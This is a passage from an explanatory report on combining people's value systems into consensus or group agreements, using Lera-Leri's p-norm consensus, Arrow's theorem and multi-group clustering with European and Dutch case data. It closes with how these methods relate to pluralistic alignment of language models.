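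The regression form is convenient but not essential. For any finite p, each number in the consensus depends only on the matching numbers in people's value systems, so a program could compute each consensus number separately. This makes the computation easy, and most of the difficulty is in obtaining the individual value systems and choosing p.

### What "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" assume

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p the "ethical principle". They take this language from the social choice researchers Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero. The case p = 1 is "utilitarian" because it minimises the sum of everyone's disagreement. The case p = ∞ is "egalitarian" because it minimises the disagreement of the person furthest from the consensus, which they connect to Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

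These names fit only if distance measures harm. Setting p = 1 minimises total harm only if the harm to each person grows in proportion to their distance from the consensus. If being twice as far away is four times as bad, the mean minimises total harm, and a utilitarian should choose p = 2. The labels are also not settled in the field. In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) calls p = 2 egalitarian and keeps "fairness" for p = ∞.

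The formula also works only if equal distances harm people equally, because it doesn't account for what each person stands to lose. If the consensus differs by 0.3 from a tenant's view of evictions, she may lose her home, while an uninvolved neighbour at the same distance loses nothing.

The comparison with Rawls is even weaker, because his worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life, while p = ∞ favours people with the most unusual opinions, who may be rich and powerful. The formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues, like the measure of regret in Elessar, uses the largest gap on any single number, not the overall disagreement of the person who disagrees most.

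### Thirty-four European countries

The larger of the two case studies uses the European Values Study. It examines the same two values, religion and permissiveness, and uses the same survey questions as the case study of Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of 34 countries, first giving each country equal influence and then giving each influence in proportion to its population.

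They report the consensus value systems but do not select norms. The table adds that step, using the weighted sum of Serramia and colleagues as the score. A positive score means the consensus favours permitting the action, and a negative score means it favours prohibition.

| | Weight of religion | Permit adoption | Permit divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal influence** | | | |
| p = 1 | 0.504 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
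| p = 2 | 0.535 | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| p = 3 | 0.548 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| p = ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Influence by population** | | | |
| p = 1 | 0.444 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| p = 2 | 0.495 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| p = 3 | 0.521 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| p = ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

Changing p affects no decision when all countries have equal influence, but when they are weighted by population, it determines whether homosexual couples may adopt. At p = 1, the consensus favours permissiveness because large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain prefer it. At p = 2, the decision on adoption has already reversed, although permissiveness still ranks slightly above religion. At p = ∞, population has no effect because the weights w_i drop out of the formula.

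The weight of 0.58 at p = ∞ is the midpoint between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94, so the other 32 countries do not affect it. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe this end of the scale as maximum fairness to the minority. The minority here is the countries with extreme averages, and being fair to them leads to a worse result for homosexual couples, the minority the norm affects.

### Energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân

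Lera-Leri and colleagues estimated the value systems of 795 participants in the Dutch energy consultation from points and written explanations, then combined them into a consensus. The table shows the consensus position of each value, where 1 is first and 5 is last. Positions that differ by no more than 0.05 count as tied.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
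|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = ∞ all five values tie. The tie is little evidence about Frisians in particular, because in any large group somebody will probably rank each value first and somebody else will rank it last, which puts every value at 3, the midpoint of 1 and 5. This kind of consensus becomes less informative about the participants as their number grows.

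The interpretations are even more sensitive to p. Each participant's interpretation here is a table of zeros and ones, so at p = 2 each entry of the consensus is the share of participants for whom a value is relevant to an option. This share is 45.2% for leadership and the option that the municipality takes the lead, 39.6% for self-determination and the option that inhabitants do it themselves, and 34.9% for nature and large-scale generation in a few places. No share reaches one half, so at p = 1, where the consensus is the median, every entry is 0 and no value is linked to any option. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5, the midpoint of 0 and 1.

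At p = 1 no option serves any value, and at p = ∞ all six options serve all five values equally, so neither extreme can guide a decision. At p = 2, if all the values count equally, the municipality option has a total of 0.79, narrowly ahead of the inhabitants' option at 0.78, while large-scale generation has 0.52. The consensus at p = 1 is empty partly because of the data. Most participants gave only a short explanation, and the estimation method often recorded a zero because someone did not mention a value, which does not mean they thought it irrelevant.

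### How to choose p

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to compute the consensus for many values of p and measure how far each consensus is from those at p = 1 and p = ∞. The transition point is the value of p at which these two distances are equal. They call values of p below it utilitarian and values above it egalitarian. Beyond another value, the limit point, raising p hardly changes the consensus.

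In the Dutch data, the transition point is about 3 for both importance and interpretation, and the limit points are 13 and 15. In the European data with influence by population, the transition points lie between 2 and 3, and the limit points are 6 and 7. The same p can therefore be utilitarian for one data set and egalitarian for another, or differ in this way between importance and interpretation within one value system. In the 2022 version of the European study, p = 2.5 was egalitarian for interpretations but slightly utilitarian for importance. To apply one principle throughout, a decision-maker should pick a p that falls on the same side of both transition points, or use two different values of p.

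They also recommend looking at what the majority gives up. In the Dutch rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest gap between a participant and the consensus from 3 positions to 2 and raises the average gap by only 8%. For the interpretations, the same change halves the largest gap, from 1 to 0.5, but makes the average gap about seven times as large.

Abia and colleagues give advice that depends more on the situation. They suggest p = 1 when people largely agree or when the outliers are a small group that wants to sabotage the process, p = ∞ when minorities need more influence, and an intermediate p when some groups are over-represented among the participants. But an intermediate p is an imprecise way to correct for uneven participation. If rich residents take part more often than poor ones, giving poor participants a larger w_i addresses the problem directly. A higher p helps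 poor residents only if their opinions are further from the consensus, and it also helps everyone else whose opinions are far from it.

A compromise can also use the total and the largest distance as two separate criteria. If they were simply added in a big group, the total would dominate, because it grows with the number of people and the largest distance does not. Researchers on group decision-making have therefore proposed reweighting the criteria to balance them. In the three-person example, as the total distance rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the largest falls from 0.60 to 0.35. A consensus weight of 0.425 puts both exactly halfway between their best and worst values. This is easier to explain to residents than p = 1.7, but treating the two criteria as equally important is also a choice.

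None of this advice determines which p is right. It also relies on the decision-maker examining the results before choosing p, so an official who has seen the European table can get either norm on adoption by choosing between p = 1 and p = 2. A council could prevent this by fixing p before anyone computes the consensus.

### Arrow's theorem and the Kemeny rule

Combining rankings is an old problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective ones. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can meet all of the following conditions when at least two people rank three or more items:

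- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everybody ranks x above y, so does the group.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where they put other items.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, shows how a reasonable method fails one of them. For every possible group ranking, it counts the pairs of items on which each person disagrees with that ranking, adds up these counts over all people, and selects the ranking with the lowest total. Suppose seven residents rank three values:

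- three residents: safety, liberty, equality;
- two residents: liberty, equality, safety;
- two residents: equality, safety, liberty.

Majorities prefer safety to liberty (5 to 2), liberty to equality (5 to 2), and equality to safety (4 to 3), so pairwise majority voting produces a cycle. The Kemeny rule selects the ranking safety, liberty, equality, which has 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 disagreements, while the next-best rankings have 10. If liberty were dropped, equality would beat safety by 4 to 3. The group's order of safety and equality therefore depends on whether liberty is included, which violates the fourth condition.

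The Kemeny rule and the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues both minimise a distance, but the Kemeny rule counts reversed pairs, while Lera-Leri and colleagues' method compares numbers. If those numbers are positions in a ranking, their method has the same weakness. With p = 2, the average positions in this example are 1.86 for safety, 2.00 for liberty and 2.14 for equality, and removing liberty again reverses the order of safety and equality.

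Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so a method that uses scores for how much each value matters can avoid its impossibility result. But the method then requires a score of 0.6 to mean the same thing whoever gives it. This is doubtful because people use rating scales differently, which is why survey researchers centre their answers. Abia and colleagues recommend the work of Amartya Sen, who extended Arrow's framework to include strengths of preference and comparisons between people.

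### Which properties the method has

It follows directly from the formula that the consensus doesn't depend on who holds which value system if everyone has equal influence, and that a value system everyone shares is the consensus. Lera-Leri and colleagues cite earlier studies of such properties, including neutrality and monotonicity, for the distance functions they use. Abia and colleagues respond that those results apply to value systems only in very special cases. Nobody has established which properties hold when a method combines interpretations as well as preferences, or which properties it ought to have.

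The best consensus also may not be unique at the two ends of the scale. In the European data, religion matters to a majority in 17 countries and permissiveness ranks higher in the other 17. With equal influence and p = 1, every weight for religion between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 gives the same total distance. Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude from their figure of 0.504 that religion ranks slightly higher in this consensus, but a weight of 0.49 would have been just as good and would have put permissiveness slightly higher.

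At p = ∞ the range can be much wider. The largest disagreement is about adoption under permissiveness, where Iceland scores 0.70 and Azerbaijan −0.85, so any consensus value must be at least 0.775 from one of them. Every other consensus value can then be any number within 0.775 of all the countries' scores. For divorce under permissiveness, anything from −0.015 to 0.325 qualifies. This probably explains why the 2022 study reports 0.234 for divorce and the 2024 study reports 0.159.

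This freedom can produce a consensus that violates Arrow's third condition. Suppose one person ranks five values C, A, B, D, E and another ranks them A, B, D, E, C. Both put A above B. They disagree most about C, which one ranks first and the other last, so the largest distance cannot be less than 2. A consensus that puts B first and A third stays within 2 positions of both people on every value, so it is optimal under the formula. A program can avoid this by finding the midpoint for each value separately, which puts A at 1.5 and B at 2.5.

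### When people mean opposite things by the same value

Abia and colleagues' main objection concerns cases like that of the two people who rank security first but disagree about guns. Suppose both give security a weight of 0.8 and thrift 0.2, and the council considers arming every household at public expense. One resident scores the proposal 1 on security and the other scores it −1, while both score it −0.5 on thrift. The mean interpretation of security is 0, so the proposal's consensus score is 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · (−0.5) = −0.1, and it is rejected.

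That number is also the average of the two residents' own scores, 0.7 and −0.9, so the decision fairly summarizes their opinions. But neither resident believes the consensus value system's reason for turning down the guns, which is that they cost too much and neither help nor harm security, the value both residents care about most.

The decision can also go wrong because the method combines importance and interpretation in separate steps. Suppose one resident gives security a weight of 0.9 and scores a proposal at 1 on it, another gives it a weight of 0.1 and scores the proposal at −1, and the proposal is neutral on everything else. Their own totals are 0.9 and −0.1, which average 0.4. The consensus has a weight of 0.5 and an interpretation of 0, so its total is 0. Combining the two separately loses the fact that the resident who cares about security is the one in favour. Abia Alonso criticises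 the method for treating two closely related steps as independent. In the European data the loss is small, at least for adoption with equal influence and p = 2, where permission scores −0.135 under the consensus and the countries' own scores average −0.128.

### Shared interpretations and other remedies

Abia and colleagues propose letting people keep their personal interpretations of values only when these differ slightly. If people hold opposite views, everyone should use one shared interpretation of each value and differ only in how important they find it. This makes their preferences directly comparable and easier to estimate, and the consensus easy to understand. But someone has to write the shared interpretation, and deciding whether "security" favours guns, for example, settles most of the argument before aggregation begins.

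Splitting the value is a better answer to this objection. If the list contains "private security" and "public security" instead of "security", one resident can give a high weight to the first and the other to the second, so their weights show the disagreement. The list becomes harder to draw up, because it needs an entry for each substantially different reading of a value. Splitting also fails when people agree on the goal but disagree about the facts. Two residents may both want fewer shootings and differ only on whether guns prevent them, and no division of the value will represent that difference.

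A third option is to merge interpretations only when they are similar enough, for instance when their variance is low, and to leave the other values out of the consensus. This avoids inventing a view that nobody holds. But in the gun example, it would leave security out of the consensus between two people who both rank it first. Abia and colleagues also mention computing several consensuses when people cluster around different interpretations, as the next section describes.

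People can also discuss their views before anyone aggregates them. Abia and colleagues cite evidence that discussion can produce agreement on what a dispute is about even when it does not settle the dispute, which would bring interpretations closer together. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see a summary of the answers after each round. Discussion takes time, though, and its outcome depends on who takes part. It can also push a group towards conformity or more extreme positions.

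### Choosing the consensus by its decisions

Abia and colleagues' most original proposal is minimal decision divergence. Since people want a consensus value system in order to make decisions, it should recommend decisions as close as possible to those that individuals' own value systems recommend. Abia Alonso turns this into a formula for people who share their interpretations. Person k's overall judgement of doing action a is the weighted sum

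$$J_k^+(a)=\sum_v w_v^k\,v^+(a)$$

where v⁺(a) is the score for doing a under value v. The judgement of skipping it, J_k⁻(a), uses the scores for skipping. The method then finds the consensus weights that minimise

$$U_p^A=\left[\sum_k\sum_a \left|J_k^+(a)-J_S^+(a)\right|^p+\left|J_k^-(a)-J_S^-(a)\right|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

For comparison, Abia Alonso also defines a version that only brings the weights themselves as close together as possible.

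Suppose three residents weight safety, liberty and thrift at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). A plan for street cameras scores 1 on safety and −1 on both liberty and thrift. The first resident judges the plan at 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the other two judge it at −0.6. With p = 1, the total distance between the residents' weights and the consensus weights is 1.6 whether the consensus adopts the first resident's weights or the second's. Adopting the first resident's weights would mean installing the cameras against the wishes of the other two. If we compare judgements of the plan instead, the total distance is 1.6 for the first resident's weights and 0.8 for the second's, which favours the second's and means the cameras are rejected.

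The two approaches agree when p = 2 and interpretations are shared, because averaging the weights also averages the judgements. They also agree for every p when there are only two values, except in the trivial case where both values judge every action alike. Minimal decision divergence therefore matters most when there are three or more values and the decision-maker wants something other than the mean.

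The formula compares scores rather than the decisions they lead to. Judgements of 0.9 and 0.3 are far apart but both recommend an action, while 0.01 and −0.01 are close but recommend opposite things. Abia and colleagues allow for other distances, including ones based on how people rank the actions or compare them in pairs, which would be closer to the stated aim. Computation grows with the number of actions, so they suggest using a sample when there are many.

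A town that knows how each person judges each action could combine those judgements directly or hold a vote, without computing a value system. A value system is useful if it explains the decisions or can handle proposals that nobody has judged yet. However, minimal decision divergence doesn't guarantee that the consensus will match people's judgements of new proposals, because it fits the weights to the actions on the list. A fair test would hold back some of the actions, compute the consensus from the rest, and check how well it predicts people's judgements of the missing ones.

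### Misreporting one's values

All these methods assume that people report their value systems sincerely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any voting rule that can elect each of three or more candidates, except a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Their theorem does not apply directly to a consensus of numbers, and how far people can manipulate the consensus depends heavily on p.

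Suppose the three residents, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, each want the consensus to be as close as possible to their own weight. With p = 2, the first resident can lower the mean from 0.47 to 0.40 by reporting 0 instead of 0.2. With p = ∞, the same false report lowers the midpoint from 0.55 to 0.45. With p = 1, it has no effect because the median stays at 0.3, and a report above 0.3 would only move the median away from 0.2.

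The difference increases with group size. Among 10,000 residents, one person can hardly move the mean, but at p = ∞ a single extreme answer can shift the consensus as much as it would among three residents. The setting that Lera-Leri and colleagues present as the fairest is therefore also the easiest to exploit, and a resident with moderate opinions has no influence without exaggerating them.

The median does not fully protect against lying either. It protects each number separately, but people usually care about the final decision, which depends on several numbers together. A resident who wants a park might overstate how far it promotes every value on the list, including ones she does not care about. The medians of several weights also may not add up to 1. In the camera example all three are 0.2, and if a program rescales them to add up to 1, a lie about one value affects the weights of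 the others.

Estimating value systems from surveys or past choices makes lying harder, because respondents may not know how their answers will count. Lying is likely to become easier once a town announces that the explanations people give in a consultation will shape its budget. Anyone can then write that a project serves leadership, cooperation and nature, and the software that processes the explanations cannot detect whether they are sincere.

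## Several agreements instead of one consensus

Even if everyone reports their values sincerely, a single consensus can represent nobody, as in the dispute over guns and security. Liscio and colleagues suggest looking for several consensuses when people split into groups like this, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm. Like the method that sorted Swiss train travellers, the algorithm finds groups with different value systems, but it also lets people interpret values differently and accounts for how far each person is willing to move from their own position.

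### How the groups form

Each agent has a table X of scores and a list Ω of weights, as defined earlier, and states two limits, called confidence bounds. The first is how far a group's table may differ from the agent's own, and the second is how far the group's weights may differ from the agent's. The goal is to divide the agents into groups, each with a shared value system that is within every member's limits.

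Agent i's utility for a possible group table X is

$$u_i(X)=-\sum_j\sum_k\left(\frac{x_{kj}-x_{i,kj}}{1-\omega_{i,j}}\right)^2$$

Under value j, the group gives alternative k a score of x_kj, and agent i gives it a score of x_{i,kj}. The agent's weight on that value is ω_{i,j}. The agent's utility is 0 if the group adopts the agent's table of scores, and negative otherwise. A disagreement lowers the utility more under a value that the agent cares about, because the denominator in the utility formula is smaller. A similar formula applies to the weights.

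The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Each agent starts from its own value system and links to every agent whose table and weights are close enough for both of them.
2. It moves slightly toward the current views of its neighbours and slightly back toward its original view.
3. It compares current views again, drops any neighbour that is now too far away for either of them, and links to agents that have come close enough.
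4. The agents repeat the last two steps until their views settle.

For the tables, the update in step 2 is

$$X_i(t+1)=P\Big[X_i(t)+\varepsilon\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}\big(X_j(t)-X_i(t)\big)+\alpha(t)\,\nabla u_i(X_i(t))\Big]$$

N_i(t) is the set of agent i's neighbours at step t, and ε sets how strongly they attract it. The gradient ∇u_i points back toward the agent's own view. Its strength, α(t), shrinks to zero over time, since otherwise neighbours would never fully agree. P moves any score outside the allowed scale to the nearest allowed score. The weights follow the same rule, with P keeping their sum at 1.

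Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use earlier results about such methods to show that, under certain conditions, all agents in a connected group end up with the same value system, the one with the highest total utility for the group. A group is connected if a chain of neighbours links every two members, even those without a direct link.

### Four friends choose how to travel

The four friends from the beginning of the report, who choose between a private car and car sharing, illustrate the formulas. They score the car's safety 7, 3, 3 and 1, and weight safety at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Although the second and third friends give the same score, if the group settled on 4, the second would lose 6.25 in utility and the third only about 2, because the second cares more about safety.

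Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do not work out an agreement for the example, but their data are enough to do so. The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

| Pair of friends | Distance between tables |
|---|---|
| Third and fourth | 4.7 |
| Second and third | 6.6 |
| First and second | 8.1 |
| Second and fourth | 8.1 |
| First and third | 11.9 |
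| First and fourth | 14.7 |

Suppose everyone's limit for tables is 7 and the limit for weights is too loose to matter. The third friend then links to the second and the fourth, and the first has no neighbours. With ε = 0.2, the fourth friend's safety score for the car moves toward the third friend's score of 3 in the first step, rising from 1 to 1.4. By the second step, the third friend's score has fallen to 2.6, and its influence raises the fourth's by another 0.24. With α = 0.05, the fourth friend's attachment to his original view lowers his score by 0.11, so he ends the step at 1.53. He and the second friend are now also close enough to link directly.

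These three eventually agree on scores for the car of 2.6 under power, 1.6 under tradition and 2.5 under safety, and scores for car sharing of 5.4, 6.4 and 5.1. Their shared weights for the three values are 0.35, 0.18 and 0.47, so car sharing wins by 5.5 to 2.4. The first friend keeps his own value system and drives. If all four friends formed a single group, car sharing would still win under all three values, and he would have to accept it.

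### What the rule does not guarantee

The links do not enforce the limits. Suppose four residents differ only on one score, which they put at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and none wants to move more than 1.2. Each links to the next, and the chain brings them all to 1.5. The first and last residents end up 1.5 from their original views, which is beyond their limits. This can happen because the rule compares neighbours' current views, which have already moved. A program could fix this by checking the final agreement against each member's original view, releasing anyone beyond their limit and recomputing.

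The utility formula also gives agents who put more weight on a value far more influence over how the group interprets it. An agent's influence is proportional to 1/(1 − ω)², where ω is the agent's weight on that value. This corrects a weakness of Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. In the earlier example, the resident who cares about security favours a proposal and the other opposes it. Their consensus scored 0 under that method, although the residents' own totals averaged 0.4. If the two formed a group under the utility formula, their agreement would score 0.49.

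However, the correction is extreme for agents who care almost entirely about one value. A weight of 0.2 gives an influence of about 1.6, while a weight of 0.9 gives 100. A resident whose true weight for "security" is 0.2 could therefore get 64 times as much influence over what "security" means by claiming a weight of 0.9.

### Dutch residents and European countries

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to the value systems of the 876 Dutch participants in the energy consultation and to those of European countries. They report 36 countries, although the earlier study that estimated these value systems lists 34. The researchers gave everyone the same limits on how far they would move, which they took from the distances between pairs of participants without asking the participants themselves. At the median limits, for example, half of all pairs are closer than the limit for tables,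 and half are closer than the limit for weights.

| Limits | Dutch groups | Distance between members' tables | European groups | Distance between members' tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | – | – |

With the tightest limits, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many much smaller ones, often with a single member. The researchers prefer the median limits, which produce far fewer groups (eight) with nearly the same range of utilities.

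They ranked the six energy options for each of these eight groups with TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an ideal best and far from an ideal worst. The rankings differ a lot between groups. The plan to supply the rest of the Netherlands with sustainable energy comes first in two groups and last in another. The researchers do not report the size of the groups, so a first place could represent hundreds of people or just one. Participants overall gave this option the fewest points, so it would be useful to check whether members of the two groups that supposedly favour it gave it more.

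The two European groups at the median limits are easier to interpret. One contains mostly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and puts religion first. The other contains mostly Western European countries and puts permissiveness first. The paper attributes the more favourable judgements of adoption by homosexual couples and divorce to the religious group, but this is almost certainly a labelling mistake, because the country data show the opposite. With the labels corrected, the scores are:

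| | Religious group | Permissive group |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, judged under religion | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| Adoption, judged under permissiveness | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| Divorce, judged under religion | −0.37 | 0.23 |
| Divorce, judged under permissiveness | 0.15 | 0.54 |

With a weighted sum, the religious group would prohibit both adoption and divorce, and the permissive group would permit both. The single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues, with p = 2 and equal influence, prohibits adoption and permits divorce, a combination that neither group would choose. This supports having several agreements, although it also looks like an ordinary compromise, since each side wins on one issue.

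The religious group's agreement also shows how uneven influence can be. If the group consists of the 17 countries where most people call religion important, Georgia, with a weight of 0.94 on religion, has about half of the total influence over how the group interprets religion. Those countries' plain average for divorce under religion is −0.16, but the value in the group's agreement is −0.37, which is much closer to Georgia's −0.50.

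### Do several agreements represent people better?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report a substantial improvement in individual utilities over the single consensus. Part of this improvement arises because they scored every method with their own utility function, which their algorithm maximises and the consensus method does not. They also compared their algorithm only with the consensus for p = 1 and p = ∞, although the natural comparison is p = 2, the mean, because the utility function squares distances.

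Splitting a group also raises total utility or leaves it unchanged, because each half can find an agreement that suits it better or keep the old one. If each of the 876 participants had their own group, everyone's utility would be 0, the highest possible, but nobody would have agreed on anything. A more informative test would compare the eight groups with eight found by ordinary clustering software, or use each group's value system to predict choices that the researchers had held back. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* at least balances how well groups fit their members against how distinct the groups are.

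A higher total utility doesn't mean everyone gains. Suppose three residents hold views of 0, 5 and 10 and weight the value equally. A single group agrees on 5, which is the second resident's exact view. If the first resident leaves, the other two agree on 7.5, and the second is 2.5 away from the agreement. People with moderate views can lose when a society splits into groups. In the Dutch study, the egalitarian consensus (p = ∞) kept all utilities for the tables between −12.33 and −8, while the new method gave most people higher utilities, but with a wider spread.

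The solutions maximise the sum of utilities within a group, which is a utilitarian criterion, although the researchers say they "could be considered an egalitarian solution". Squaring the distances does give large disagreements more weight. The researchers also argue that the result is fairer because people can reject an agreement that exceeds their limits. This would protect them if the rule enforced the limits and if leaving the group meant that its decisions no longer applied to them.

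The studies don't test the practical case for decentralisation either. If agents exchange data only with neighbours, no single server has to store everyone's values, which helps protect privacy. But in both studies every agent could access every other agent at each step, and a program would have to reveal or compare the agents' original value systems to form the first links.

### When one law must bind everyone

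*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* defines a society's value system as several group value systems plus an assignment of each agent to one of them. This describes the disagreement accurately, but a society with several value systems may still need a single rule for everyone on some matters, such as a speed limit.

The simplest solution is to give each group its own rules instead of a common law. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different energy policies in areas where one group has a large majority. This works when people who agree live near each other and their choices mainly affect themselves. But the researchers grouped people by similar values and have no data on where the members live. Wind turbines are also visible from the next village, and drivers from different groups use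 the same roads. Even the four friends are not fully independent, because car sharing costs more per person when one of them drives alone.

Separate rules can also leave individuals worse off. An Albanian woman who needs a divorce would gain nothing from an agreement among religious countries that reflects her neighbours' views. A state that allows group rules would still need hard constraints to protect certain rights in every group. People would also need a way to challenge the group the software assigns them to. Liscio and colleagues likewise call for explicit channels of dissent.

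Alternatively, the groups could bargain over a common rule. *Value engineering for autonomous agents* proposes that software agents aggregate their values by negotiating norms that align with them. Like the negotiations in Nova, this can produce solutions that nobody listed beforehand. Groups with different priorities can also trade, each conceding on the issues it cares about least.

The result depends on what each group gets if talks fail. Suppose rule X gives group A a utility of 0.9 and group B 0.3, while rule Y gives each of them 0.6. The Nash rule from the section on participatory budgets multiplies the groups' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If both would get 0, it selects Y, because 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36 is higher than 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27. If A would get 0.5 and B still 0, it selects X, which A prefers, because 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.12 is higher than 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06.

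The number of groups also affects the outcome. If A split into three identical groups, each with its own place in the product, X would win by 0.22 to 0.13 even with no fallback. The Dutch participants formed 3, 8 or 45 groups depending on limits the researchers chose, so whoever sets the limits affects the bargain. Weighting each group by its size would prevent this, but it would give small groups less protection.

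### Reaching one decision by argument

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, look for one binding decision by comparing arguments instead of counting votes. In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana. The law requires the home to call the police, the parents want it to alert only them, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy. The program finds two sets of arguments that are consistent and counter every objection, one for calling the police and one against.

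To choose between the sets, the program compares the values behind them, ranking legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, benefit to customers and health. Under one principle, a set wins if it has, for each value in the other set, a value that is at least as important. The home then calls the police, because only the police's set includes legality. Another principle compares the least important values, and the result is a tie because both sets include health.

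The program can explain its decision more clearly than a weighted average of eight value systems could. But Liao and colleagues assume that the order of the values is given. If the family's order applied instead, with responsibility above legality, the first principle would rule out involving the police. The method therefore works best when people accept a common order but disagree about what follows from it, whereas people in separate value groups have no common order.

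### Deliberation and citizens' assemblies

People can also work out a common rule by talking to each other. Abia and colleagues describe aggregation as imposing a consensus and deliberation as building one through voluntary compromise. In a discussion, participants can raise concerns that no survey asked about, and they can change their minds. Deliberation also doesn't require knowing people's value systems in advance, so it may suit a small government that can't afford the surveys.

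However, deliberation is less consistent than aggregation, which always gives the same answer for the same data. Like voting, deliberation also suffers from uneven participation. Liscio and colleagues add that online discussions without moderators are often poor because they become polarised and exclude people. Human moderators improve these discussions, but large ones need many moderators. Software could do some of the moderating or help people reflect. In one example, a resident's estimated values differ noticeably from society's, and her software agent helps her find out whether the list of values missed one of hers, the software estimated her values wrongly, or she really disagrees with society.

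Citizens' assemblies make participation more even by inviting people at random, although those who accept may still differ from those who decline. In probably the best-known case, the 99 members of Ireland's assembly discussed the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion over several weekends in 2017, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum the following year, 66.4% of voters supported removing the constitutional restrictions. The members disagreed deeply, but their recommendation was close to what the wider public accepted. The assembly may not have changed the outcome, since the public may already have supported reform. A third of voters opposed the change, which applied to them too.

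France's climate convention went less smoothly. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Members of an assembly can agree on a proposal, but someone else usually has to enact it.

Several agreements can still help when a society has to choose one law. An organiser could use them to invite people from every value group, not just from every age group and region. Officials could check a draft law against each group's agreement to see who would object and why. Both would need to know how large each group is and whether its members recognise themselves in the value system the algorithm assigns them.

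## What these methods offer pluralistic AI alignment

A company that trains a language model for the public faces much the same choice as a town with several value groups. It can settle on one set of values for everybody, or look for a way to keep the differences. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI that serves people whose values differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three versions of it:

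- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can take on a specified outlook, such as a culture or an ethical theory, and answer faithfully from it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as the people in a chosen population do.

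*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of someone asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton model would present the options of expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving them as they are. A model steered towards people with limited mobility would base its answer on their priorities. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three options, a distributional model would give those answers in the same proportions.

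Each version of pluralism has a weakness. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision creates false balance by including a fringe view. Steering can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

Standard alignment training seems to make models less distributional. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after this training with survey answers from people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They measured the distance between the two distributions of answers, which is 0 when they match. Training raised the distance between Google's Gemma model and the American answers from 0.36 to 0.52. Every model they tested moved further from people's answers on this survey, although GPT-3 moved closer on a personality questionnaire. All of these models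 are at least two years old.

Anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic also has to specify which people the claim refers to. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly. Of the 70 works they collected on pluralistic alignment and related topics, only 29 stated both an aim and a group of real people clearly enough to classify. Most of these 29 concern steering or distributions. The four on Overton pluralism all refer to a whole population rather than a country or subgroup.

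### Which aim each method serves

A consensus value system serves none of the three aims directly, because it resolves the disagreement they are meant to preserve. Lera-Leri and colleagues present it as an answer to "pluralistic value alignment", by which they mean aligning one system with a group of people who disagree. A consensus is useful where the model must behave the same way for everyone, as when a developer sets its default tone or decides what it refuses.

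Several agreements, one for each group, suit pluralistic alignment better than a single agreement. A developer could steer the model to the value system of any group, or have it give one answer per group as an overview of reasonable opinion. Modular Pluralism, an existing system with a similar structure, combines a base model with models of particular communities and uses another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views itself.

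Even several agreements lose too much variation for distributional pluralism, because all members of a group would give the same answer. It would be better to skip the aggregation, work out what each of the 876 Dutch value systems recommends, and count how many recommend each option.

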